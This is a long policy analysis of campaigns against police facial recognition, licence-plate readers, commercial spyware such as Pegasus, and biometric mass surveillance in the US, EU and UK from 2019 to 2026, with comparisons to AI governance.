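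New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. According to Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing*, supporters of repeal complained that the ban restricted officers too much. In July 2022 the council voted to let police request searches when investigating violent crimes. Politico later obtained records of the first 15 searches that went ahead. Nine found no match, three of the other six matches were wrong, and police made one arrest. The sample is small, but these are poor results for a change that its supporters had presented as urgent.

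The city's police also had access to live facial recognition through Project NOLA, a private non-profit with its own camera network. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that officers had for about two years received automatic alerts when the cameras recognised someone on a watchlist, although the 2022 rules allowed searches only for specific suspects in violent crimes. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April. A council's control over what its police department buys is of limited use if a private group supplies the same service free.

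Other police forces asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. San Francisco officers sent pictures to a regional intelligence centre and to police in Daly City, but none of the searches succeeded, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Police in Austin, Texas, made 13 requests to a nearby department, and some led to arrests. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought the city's ban let his officers use information from outside agencies. Chad Marlow of the ACLU told The Markup it did not, because officers could not spend any working time on facial recognition. EFF recommends that bans explicitly cover information from other agencies' searches. Austin's rules already did, with some exceptions, so bans with this wording still need someone to check what officers are doing.

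The evidence in favour of police facial recognition goes beyond anecdotes. A 2024 study of more than 250 US cities by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues linked police use of the technology to lower rates of violent crime and homicide. However, cities choose whether to adopt it, and those that do may also be changing their policing in other ways. The study is a reason to doubt that bans are harmless, but it cannot establish how large any harm is.

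### Mobile Fortify

City bans do not apply to federal agents, and this mattered much more after Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using the Mobile Fortify app in May 2025. An agent photographs someone's face with a phone, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to compare with government records. If there is no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints instead. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that the results include biographical details and any deportation order.

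The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* collects documents and press reports about the app. People cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps their pictures for 15 years even if the app finds no match. Agents had used the app about 100,000 times by February 2026.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and CBP, justifies Mobile Fortify in its *AI Use Case Inventory* on the grounds that agents often have little information about the people they meet and would otherwise have to check several separate systems. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*, the department also told The Washington Post that it had "formal privacy oversight" and strict limits on how agents use the data. But the inventory rated the app as high-impact, and ICE put it into use before finishing its testing, impact assessment,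 independent review and appeal process, which the inventory listed as still in progress.

In November 2025 a coalition led by EPIC (2025) told the department to stop using Mobile Fortify immediately, but it did not. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes agents using the app in early 2026 during a large immigration operation in Minneapolis, which had banned its own police from using facial recognition five years earlier. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) reports on video of Border Patrol agents scanning teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois. In Maine, people who had been observing immigration arrests said in a lawsuit that agents had run face searches on them. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*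 (Kimery, 2026) explains how such records can later affect screening at the border.

Local police may soon have similar access. ICE plans to offer a second app to local agencies that help it enforce immigration law, potentially more than 1,000 of them. Cox reports that the app would search hundreds of millions of images. At a given match threshold, searching a database that large makes false matches more likely.

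Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 over its immigration operations, including its use of Mobile Fortify. By 1 November the court had granted them no relief, and the judge was due to rule on 17 November on whether to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

### The surviving bans and the campaign against Flock

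About twenty city bans on police facial recognition probably still stood in late 2026, along with the state limits in Vermont and Maine. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in the next two years. In February 2021, however, Vice called Minneapolis the 16th city with a ban, so the total depends on what counts as one. New Orleans has since dropped its ban, and other cities may have changed their laws with less publicity.

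By 2026 campaigners had turned to automated licence-plate readers, especially those made by Flock Safety. These cameras record the plate of every passing car with the time and place. Police can search the records later, and departments can let forces elsewhere in the country search them too. Flock had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities by August, according to Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce*. Police were using the readers every day, as San Francisco's police had not been doing with facial recognition in 2019, and this should have made the readers harder to ban.

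Around 300 local and state governments nevertheless cancelled or declined to renew Flock contracts in 2026, according to Secure Justice, a campaign group that also belonged to the San Francisco coalition. Those 300 are about one in twenty of the communities that Flock serves. Ninety governments ended their contracts in August alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). In December Flock announced that it would cut 28% of its workforce.

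Concern about immigration enforcement was a large part of the reason cities moved against licence-plate readers. In Bloomington, Indiana, residents protested in January that federal agents might use the readers, and the council voted unanimously in October to ban them. Isabel Piedmont-Smith, who co-sponsored the ban, said that the city had to protect residents from federal overreach, according to Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026). In San Diego, out-of-state and federal agencies had access to the city's data for months in 2025. The police chief called this "an honest miss" and said that nobody had used the data for immigration cases, according to KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026).

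San Diego's council rejected a ban in June 2026. Two lawsuits then alleged that the cameras had caused misidentifications, one of which led to a police shooting. A journalist revealed that investigators had used the cameras to track a domestic-violence victim's car while looking into an officer's relationship with her. In November, the council voted unanimously to end the programme, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*.

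Republican states also acted. Florida banned licence-plate readers on state highways and Texas suspended state funding for Flock, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *At least 10 US agencies restrict Flock technology*. Voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras too. The conservative outlet Blaze Media covered the cancellations sympathetically, although Centers (2026) warned in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* that other companies sell similar equipment.

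Police have more to lose from giving up these cameras than they did from giving up facial recognition. San Diego's mayor, Todd Gloria, said the cameras help officers solve serious crimes, recover stolen cars and find missing people. Police in Bloomington said they had helped solve murders and rapes. The mayor of Dunwoody, Georgia, said they had reduced the city's crime rate, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026), but crime can fall for many other reasons. Tempe, Arizona, switched its cameras off in August, and a month later its police chief said his officers had been unable to solve some crimes since then. He may well be right, but a month is too short to measure the effect.

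Evidence of misuse is also incomplete. Atlanta audited 115,578 searches from 2026 and marked 0.07% for further review, but an audit can miss a search that an officer justified with a false reason. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian-leaning law firm, has documented nearly 300 cases of misuse or error nationwide, including officers who stalked former partners.

Some cities chose limits instead of a ban. Cleveland renewed its contract but allowed only its own police access. Tempe passed a ban that still lets officers get plate data with a court order, or accept it from another agency if they did not ask for the search, according to ABC15's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban police use of automated license*. That condition rules out the kind of request Austin's police made. The council in Providence, Rhode Island, voted for a ban in December, but the mayor promised to veto it, according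 to The Providence Focal's *Providence City Council Bans Flock License Plate Readers* (2026).

### The absence of catastrophic-risk organisations

None of the 27 groups in the San Francisco coalition was a catastrophic-risk organisation, and there is no sign that one played a significant part in the later bans or the campaign against Flock. The most likely exception is Encode, which has roots in both movements. The absence of catastrophic-risk organisations is not very surprising, because they mostly worked on future AI systems, and a ban on police face searches in Oakland would not make those safer.

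The digital-rights groups won these local campaigns without the catastrophic-risk organisations, but they have had much less success against Mobile Fortify, a federal identification system. Mobile Fortify is also closer to what the catastrophic-risk organisations fear, because a small group trying to take over a country would have more use for it than for Tempe's traffic cameras.

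## Campaigns against commercial spyware after the Pegasus revelations, 2019 to 2026

Companies sell governments commercial spyware that can secretly take over a target's phone from another continent. In 2019 a United Nations expert asked every country to suspend the trade. By the end of 2026 opponents of the trade had won a blacklisting, a presidential order and a court injunction, but more countries were still buying the software.

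### What spyware gives its buyer

The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Once it is on a phone, the spyware's operator can copy messages, contacts and call logs and switch on the microphone and camera, according to OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. Encrypted messaging offers little protection because encryption hides messages only while they travel between phones, and the spyware reads them on the phone itself.

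Early Pegasus attacks relied on tricking the target into tapping a link. Carmen Aristegui, a Mexican journalist, received dozens of texts made to look as if they came from the US embassy, her bank or her colleagues. Another was a request for help finding a missing daughter. A wary target could stay safe by not tapping the link. Later versions of Pegasus needed no tap. Phones process some incoming data before the owner sees it, and an attacker who knows of a flaw in that process can use it to get in. Owners cannot prevent this by being careful, and the manufacturer cannot repair a flaw it does not know about.

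Few governments can find the phone security flaws that spyware exploits. NSO licenses its tools to agencies around the world, including some with no hacking capability, as Jacobs notes in *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market*. The company can sell the same research to many customers. It also profits from keeping the flaws secret, which leaves everyone else's phone vulnerable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in April 2026 that about 100 countries had access to spyware and similar tools, according to KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

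### The argument for lawful use

NSO says that Pegasus is for collecting data from "specific individuals, suspected to be involved in serious crime and terror" (quoted in Forbidden Stories' *About the Pegasus Project*, 2021). Used that way, it is targeted surveillance, which digital-rights groups do not always oppose. Criminals use encrypted apps, and a traditional wiretap reveals little of what they write there. Hacking one suspect's phone with a judge's permission does less damage to other people's privacy than weakening encryption for everyone. OCCRP reports that known criminals were among the apparent targets, so governments used Pegasus for its stated purpose at least some of the time.

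It is hard to find buyers who will not misuse spyware. David Friedman, NSO's chairman since November 2025, has said that preventing abuse depends on "finding trustworthy clients". But a European Parliament inquiry concluded that 14 member states had bought Pegasus and found signs of misuse in ten countries besides Hungary, according to Infostart's *Az ICE elismerte* (2026). If EU membership does not make a client trustworthy, it is hard to see what test a seller could use. Spyware also collects far more than a wiretap, because a phone may hold years of private messages and photographs unrelated to the investigation.

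### The 2019 call for a moratorium

In May 2019 David Kaye, an independent expert who reported to the UN Human Rights Council as special rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended an immediate halt to the trade in privately developed surveillance tools until governments had put human-rights safeguards in place (United Nations, 2019). The halt covered the tools' "export, sale, transfer, use or servicing" (WorldECR, 2019). Because it included use and servicing, it would have applied to spyware that governments already owned. Kaye also asked companies to write limits into their contracts, build in features that detect misuse, and submit to human-rights audits.

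The council did not take up the idea. Its resolution on the subject that July did not mention Kaye's report, according to Computer Weekly's *UN resolution ignores special rapporteur's call for halt to spyware sales*. Morocco, which reporters later identified as a probable NSO customer, co-sponsored the resolution. Kaye was asking the industry's customers to stop buying but had no power to make them. Campaigners faced the same problem when they later called for a halt to biometric mass surveillance.

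### What the list of 50,000 numbers proves

In July 2021 more than 80 journalists from 17 news organisations published the Pegasus Project. Forbidden Stories, a non-profit newsroom in Paris, and Amnesty International had obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's customers had selected for surveillance. Reporters identified the owners of just over 1,000 of the numbers. At least 188 were journalists, and the list also included activists, diplomats and at least ten heads of state.

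Amnesty's technicians examined 67 of the phones. They found that Pegasus had infected 23 and that someone had tried to infect another 14. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. Android phones also keep fewer of the records the technicians needed, so a phone without traces was not necessarily clean.

The timing is the best evidence that the list was connected to Pegasus. On 27 of the phones, the technicians found 84 traces of the spyware that dated from soon after the phone's number appeared on the list. The gap was under 20 minutes for 59 of these traces and under a minute for 15. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, reviewed Amnesty's methods and agreed with its conclusions.

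NSO denied that the phone numbers were a list of targets. Its lawyers suggested that they came from lookups in a database that mobile networks use to see whether a phone is connected. Karsten Nohl, a security researcher, told OCCRP that such lookups have long been part of surveillance, because an attacker needs to know whether the phone is on. The numbers could therefore have come from these lookups and still have been collected for surveillance.

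The list does not show how many phones NSO's customers hacked. The 37 phones with traces were 55% of those tested, but that share cannbe applied to all 50,000 numbers because the 67 phones tested were not a random sample. They belonged to people whom reporters could identify, and journalists and politicians are much easier to identify than drug traffickers. The same bias affects the count of 188 journalists. The list is strong evidence that several governments used Pegasus against their critics, but poor evidence of how often they used it against criminals.

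### Blacklisting and a conditional ban

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on its Entity List. American firms need a licence to export to companies on the list, and officials refuse these licences by default (Techdirt, *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist*, 2021). NSO could still sell Pegasus to other governments, but buying American technology became harder.

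NSO took the listing seriously. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that the company spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying from 2020 to 2024. The listing did less to constrain the people who knew how to build spyware. *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) reports that by 2024 Shalev Hulio, NSO's former chief executive, was working with old colleagues in a group of new cybersecurity ventures.

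American officials also had a personal reason to act. CircleID's *Biden administration bans federal agencies from using commercial spyware* (2023) reports that attackers had used such spyware to target at least 50 federal employees in ten countries, including several at the US embassy in Uganda. In March 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14093* (2023), which restricts federal agencies' use of commercial spyware.

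The order restricts spyware only under certain conditions, though news reports often call it a ban. Before using a product, an agency must consider two kinds of risk. One is to the US government itself, for example because a foreign government has used the product to break into American officials' devices. The other is misuse abroad, which includes cases where the vendor sells to systematically repressive governments or where a foreign government has used its spyware against journalists or dissidents. If the agency finds a significant risk of either kind, it may not use the product. Otherwise, one of six senior officials must certify that the product is safe, and the agency must normally give the White House seven days' notice. The same officials can waive a prohibition for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances.

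The order lets the agency that wants the spyware judge its risks. Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the order does not cover government-made spyware or mention state and local police. Because the order applies only to remote access, it does not restrict ICE's use of Cellebrite tools to extract data from phones in its possession. ICE set aside $96 million for these tools in a contract described in Neal's *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (2026).

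A more basic limit is that the misuse test concerns foreign governments and foreign persons. The Constitution and other laws would apply to an American agency that wanted to spy on American critics, but the agency's intentions would not count against the product under this test.

### WhatsApp v. NSO

Meta's messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. NSO argued that it should share its customers' legal immunity because it sold only to governments. The Supreme Court declined to hear that argument in 2023, and the trial court found NSO liable in late 2024, according to Clubic's *Spyware Pegasus* (2026). In May 2025 a jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled the award excessive and cut it to about $4 million, as Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*.

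Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. This was the more serious blow, because NSO had warned that such an order could put it out of business, according to *Meta declares war on Israeli spyware firm* (Singh, 2026). NSO appealed, and in May 2026 twelve civil-rights organisations filed briefs opposing the appeal.

A month later, Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. In *Fighting Spyware* (2026), Meta said that it had disrupted NSO-linked attempts to lure people to malicious websites and had removed test accounts that NSO had created. Its evidence in court was testimony from one of its investigators, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO. Meta withheld details of how he did this because NSO could use them to avoid detection. In October the judge denied the request because Meta had not provided "clear and convincing evidence", according to *Judge denies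 WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026).

Natalia Krapiva of Access Now said that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Hamilton's position is also reasonable, because NSO could hardly answer a technical accusation without seeing the technical evidence. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in September 2024 because it feared exposing security information. The critics' need to keep information secret worked against them in court, just as secrecy about the surveillance programmes had in Congress.

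Victims have had less success than WhatsApp in US courts. Journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO after attackers used Pegasus on their phones. A federal court dismissed their case in September 2026, even though an appeals court had overturned an earlier dismissal. Their lawyers plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

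### ICE, Paragon and NSO's new owners

Paragon Solutions, another company founded in Israel, presented itself as the ethical alternative and said it sold only to the United States and allied democracies. Like Pegasus, its spyware, Graphite, can infect a phone without the user clicking anything. Early in 2025 WhatsApp found that attackers had used Graphite against about 90 of its users, and Citizen Lab confirmed that journalists and activists in Italy were among the victims. Paragon said it ended its Italian contracts because the authorities had declined its offer to help find out whether they had used Graphite against a journalist.

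ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024. The Biden administration quickly suspended it to check whether it complied with the executive order. The Trump administration revived the contract in August 2025, after an American private equity firm bought Paragon. A procurement notice recorded the contract as closed in January 2026. In April 2026, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved the use of spyware against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers who relied on encrypted messages. He said ICE complied with the executive order, but did not name the product.

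In May the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner, but would not say whether the agency could still use Paragon's tools through another company, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). In July Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the homeland security committee, was still demanding that ICE explain the purchase, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*. The public does not know which product ICE uses, or whether the agency uses it on people inside the United States.

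Even an agency that applied the executive order conscientiously could have found Paragon hard to judge. The Italian cases look like the kind of misuse abroad that the order addresses. However, under the order, agencies must also consider whether a vendor has cancelled contracts that create such risks, as Paragon did in Italy. An agency could argue for either conclusion, and the order does not require it to publish its reasoning.

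NSO has also moved towards American ownership. Investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds took control in autumn 2025, and Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and once President Trump's bankruptcy lawyer, became chairman. He wants to sell to American police forces. Panagiotopoulos suggests that the Entity List might no longer affect NSO if it became a US company, because the list applies only to foreign firms. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, but by then the administration had lifted sanctions on three people connected with Predator, another spyware product.

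### An uneasy coalition

The campaign needed several kinds of expertise, as well as money and government powers. Citizen Lab and Amnesty could show that spyware had been on a particular phone, and journalists could find out who owned the phone and why a government might be interested. Meta had server records and enough money for a lawsuit that has lasted seven years. Security officials could use export controls and federal purchasing rules, powers that no campaign group has.

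These allies wanted different things. Meta has a strong interest in stopping attacks on WhatsApp, but digital-rights groups also object to how much data companies like Meta collect. In June 2026 Meta announced a large contribution to a fund for anti-spyware organisations, so some of its critics may now depend partly on its money. The officials were the least reliable allies. They had good reason to fear foreign spyware on their own phones, but that gave them no reason to oppose spyware that an American company sells to an American agency. Both Paragon and NSO now have American owners, and NSO is looking for American customers.

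### Which measures worked

The injunction has probably been the strongest legal measure, because it binds NSO whoever is president. But it protects only WhatsApp and its users, and the failed contempt motion shows how hard it is to enforce. The Entity List has cost NSO money and may have reduced customers' confidence, but officials have to identify each new company before they can list it. The executive order delayed ICE's contract with Paragon and might have stopped it under a different administration, but a president can revoke the order without asking Congress.

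Voluntary codes have achieved the least so far. France and Britain lead the Pall Mall Process, an international effort begun in 2024 to agree on responsible use of commercial hacking tools. Its principles are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. NSO now says its safeguards closely match these principles and advertises its participation in the process, though Panagiotopoulos calls that participation "alleged". The code does little to restrain NSO if the company can cite it in its own favour. There is still a case for the process, because an American blacklist does not bind other governments that buy spyware, and some of them might eventually accept common rules.

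Forensic work produced two other results. According to Meta, Citizen Lab's discovery of a flaw led Apple to update more than a billion devices. This may have protected more people than any court has, although only until somebody found another flaw. In 2026 a Greek court convicted executives of a spyware company, which Meta describes as the first criminal conviction of its kind. People remain criminally liable after they leave a company, so the risk of prosecution may deter them from starting again under another name.

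These efforts have not ended the spyware trade. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told KUNR that US pressure on the industry had peaked under Biden and was now weakening.

### Catastrophic-risk organisations and the comparison with AI

There is no sign that catastrophic-risk organisations played a significant part in these campaigns. Meta described the groups that supported it in 2026 as security researchers, privacy advocates and digital-rights experts. Yet a small group trying to seize power could use spyware to read the messages of opposition politicians and journalists.

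The campaign also resembles some of these organisations' proposals for AI, which would control a few suppliers instead of many users. In November 2026 the Commerce Department used the same Entity List, with the same presumption of refusal, against the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others because advanced chips might reach unauthorised users, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

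Controls on chips may work better than controls on spyware, because making chips requires a factory as well as expertise. Hulio and his colleagues could take their expertise to a new company and build spyware there. Mistakes in chip controls would do more harm, however, because universities and hospitals also need advanced chips, whereas Pegasus has no ordinary civilian use.

A digital-rights group can consistently support the blacklisting of NSO and oppose a register of chip buyers, because restrictions on spyware also limit the state, while restrictions on chips may require the state to monitor buyers.

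## International calls to halt biometric mass surveillance, 2020 to 2026

In the early 2020s, campaigners and United Nations officials asked governments to stop using facial recognition to monitor public spaces. Governments were the technology's main users, as they were of the spyware on which David Kaye sought a moratorium. The European Union later passed a law, but it restricts only some police uses and lets each member state allow exceptions.

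### Bans, moratoriums and regulated permission

A ban is permanent, so police cannot resume using a technology by improving it. A moratorium stops its use until someone shows that certain conditions are met. Regulated permission lets police use the technology as long as they follow rules, such as asking a judge first.

These forms differ mainly in what the police have to prove. Under a moratorium, they must show that the technology in general is acceptable before anyone uses it, while under regulated permission they only have to justify the particular use they propose. The effect of a moratorium depends heavily on how its conditions are worded, because it becomes a ban if they are impossible to meet and a short delay if they are easy.

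### The calls of 2021

In June 2021, six organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, made the most far-reaching demand in Access Now's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021). They asked for "an outright ban on uses of facial recognition and remote biometric recognition technologies" to conduct mass surveillance or to single out minorities and dissidents for surveillance. The ban would cover governments and companies in any space open to the public, and prosecutors could not use the results as evidence.

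The drafters considered and rejected a moratorium. They wrote that "no technical or legal safeguards could ever fully eliminate the threat", so more research would only confirm the need for a ban. They also argued that greater accuracy would just make the systems better at surveillance. Amnesty International (2021) said it wanted the letter to help groups move from asking for a moratorium to asking for a ban.

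This argument explains why a low error rate, like the one London's police report, would not satisfy the signatories. They were less convincing about benefits, which they said would "always be vastly outweighed" by violations of rights. This claim covers every possible use, including a search for a kidnapped child, but the letter did not weigh any use individually.

More than 200 organisations and individuals signed Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*, including EPIC and Fight for the Future but not FLI. It calls biometric surveillance an "existential threat" to human rights, a phrase catastrophic-risk organisations normally reserve for threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

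In September 2021 OHCHR, the office of then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Michelle Bachelet, recommended a moratorium on states' use of remote biometric recognition in public. It would last "at least until the authorities responsible can demonstrate compliance" with privacy and data protection rules and show that the systems had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. States would also have to adopt a set of safeguards that Bachelet had recommended earlier.

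Bachelet sets a much stricter test elsewhere in her report, where she says states should suspend high-risk technology such as live facial recognition "until it is ensured that their use cannot violate human rights". A police force might meet the first test with good accuracy figures and an independent audit, but none could meet the second, because officers can misuse any tool. A government could therefore read her recommendation as either a pause or something close to a ban.

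Her office called for moratoriums again a year later, according to Biometric Update's *UN human rights office warns biometrics and digital ID among surveillance tools*. The UN's *Resolution 54/21 on the Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023) raised concerns about whether remote biometric surveillance was proportionate. Neither the call nor the resolution obliged governments to stop any surveillance.

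The European Parliament (2021) asked for both bans and a moratorium that October. The moratorium would cover police use of facial recognition to identify people, except victims of crime. It would last until the technical standards fully respected fundamental rights, the results were free of bias, the law provided strict safeguards, and there was "empirical evidence of the necessity and proportionality" of using the technology. This last condition is the most demanding, because police would have to show that facial recognition achieves something they could not achieve by less intrusive means.

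Members wanted a permanent ban on automated recognition of other features, such as gait and voice, in public. They also wanted to ban any police processing of biometric data "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". Campaigners celebrated the resolution as a call for a ban, but it called for a ban only on mass surveillance, not on all police facial recognition. The non-binding resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to Pingen's *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing* (2021).

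### The Reclaim Your Face petition

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that grew to 76 organisations from 20 EU countries, used a European citizens' initiative, the EU's official form of petition, to demand a law to "permanently end indiscriminate and arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometric data" that could lead to mass surveillance. The European Commission registered the initiative. A million signatures, including the required minimum in at least seven member states, would have obliged the Commission to respond and the Parliament to debate the topic (Statewatch, 2021).

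The Reclaim Your Face coalition collected 78,092 signatures for its European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), less than 8% of the million it needed, according to its *How do we make a change?* Almost 30,000 came from Germany. The coalition's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) points out that only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached a million, and that all six had used targeted advertising on social media. The coalition refused on principle to use targeted advertising because it depends on tracking people.

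The campaign had more influence on officials than on the public. Serbia withdrew a draft law on biometric video surveillance in September 2021 after a long campaign by one of the coalition's partners, and Portugal later withdrew a similar proposal. The EU's two main data-protection bodies also called for a ban in June 2021. It is hard to know how much of this the petition caused, because many of the same groups were already lobbying these governments in other ways.

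### What Article 5 prohibits

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits live facial recognition by police but also contains a detailed system for permitting it. Since February 2025, Article 5 has barred police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, police may use it where strictly necessary to:

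- search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a foreseeable terrorist attack;
- find or identify a suspect in one of a list of serious offences, if the country punishes that offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must first pass a law specifying which of these purposes and offences it allows. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use, they need approval from a judge or an independent authority, who must limit the time, the place and the people involved. In an emergency they can start without approval if they ask for it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the results.

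Police cannot act against someone on the basis of a match alone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines require two trained people to confirm the match separately. This check is useful only if they do more than repeat the software's comparison, which is all the witness in Detroit did.

The prohibition also applies only to law enforcement, so it does not cover a shop that scans its customers to catch thieves on its own behalf. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas argue in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) that the exceptions are vague too. They include a list of 16 offences, but member states define some of these differently, including rape, so the same search could be legal in one state and illegal in another. Police register their systems in a non-public part of the database.

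### The security case for exceptions

Live facial recognition is most useful when police have very little time. If someone abducts a child and takes her through a railway station, an alert within seconds might let officers reach her, while searching the recordings the next day might only show where she had been. The same is true of a known attacker heading to a crowded event. In these cases police are looking for one person, for a reason they can explain to a judge, as they normally do in targeted surveillance.

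However, the cameras must scan everyone to find that person. A city also needs to install the cameras and software before the emergency, and officials can then propose other uses at little extra cost. The 2021 letter called this function creep. Its claim that police already had enough resources to keep people safe is too broad to be persuasive about every abduction. A narrow exception seems reasonable if judges are willing to refuse requests and the public can see how often they do. Article 5 partly addresses this by requiring annual reports on authorisations and their results.

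### Searches of recorded footage

The AI Act treats searches of recorded footage much more leniently, as Giannini and Tas describe. It classes them as high-risk, so police may carry them out if they follow certain rules.

| | Live scanning | Search of recorded footage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk use |
| Approval by a judge or independent authority | Before each use, or requested within 24 hours in an emergency | Requested before use or up to 48 hours later, with no emergency needed |
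| Identifying a potential suspect | Needs approval | Needs no approval |

One argument for treating recordings differently from live footage is that officers have more time to check a match before they approach anyone. Giannini and Tas reply that recordings may be the greater threat, because police can search far more material and identify someone months after a demonstration. A person deciding whether to attend a protest has little reason to care whether police will identify her that afternoon or the following week.

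Police do not yet have to follow even these weaker rules. In March 2026 the Parliament voted to delay the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications*. The delay became law in July, and the first of these requirements now take effect in December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the main limits on these searches come from data-protection law and national rules.

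### The national-security exclusion

None of these rules apply to AI systems that governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exclusion applies regardless of who operates the system, so it can benefit a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency.

The word "exclusively" should limit this exemption. If an intelligence service and the police share a camera network, the police would still have to obey Article 5 when they use it to investigate crimes. But another article on Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, and a government that wants to watch a protest movement can usually describe the movement as a threat to either. The Commission's guidelines call for a narrow reading, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and courts will have to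 decide whether governments follow it.

### Hungary and the United Kingdom

The distinction between live and recorded images soon became relevant to protesters in Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to ban events that broke a law restricting what children can be shown about homosexuality, and to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. The obvious target was Budapest Pride, whose participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

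Police would almost certainly have broken Article 5 if they had scanned the march live to find people to fine, because attending a banned march is a minor offence and not one of those listed. The prohibition probably would not have applied if they had photographed the crowd and searched for the faces later. Under the Commission's guidelines, police cannot avoid the prohibition with a short artificial delay, but not every later search counts as live. Tens of thousands of people marched that June despite the threat, and the police later said they would not fine them. An unknown number of others may have stayed at home.

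Data-protection authorities have so far been readier to act against companies than against police. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, their enforcement on related matters before the AI Act all targeted the private sector. In 2022, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview AI, which had built a database of faces from online pictures, €20 million.

Britain is outside the EU, so Article 5 does not apply there, and its police have been expanding live facial recognition without a specific law to govern it. The government announced ten new camera vans for seven forces in August 2025, and in January 2026 it said it would raise the number to 50. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests with the technology in a year, about one for every 3,000 faces scanned. Many of those arrested were presumably wanted by the police, and catching them is a benefit. But the figures do not show how many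 of them officers would have found anyway, and the European Parliament's necessity condition would require that evidence.

The London approach would be hard to reconcile with Article 5. Officers compare passers-by with a long list of people wanted for various offences, and no judge approves each deployment. The government began consulting on a legal framework in December 2025, when it was already buying more vans. Bachelet had recommended putting safeguards in place first. Safety Not Surveillance, a coalition formed in June 2024, wants an outright ban. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* lists 25 partners, including Amnesty UK, Big Brother Watch and Liberty, but no catastrophic-risk organisation.

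### Comparing moratoriums on biometrics and superintelligence

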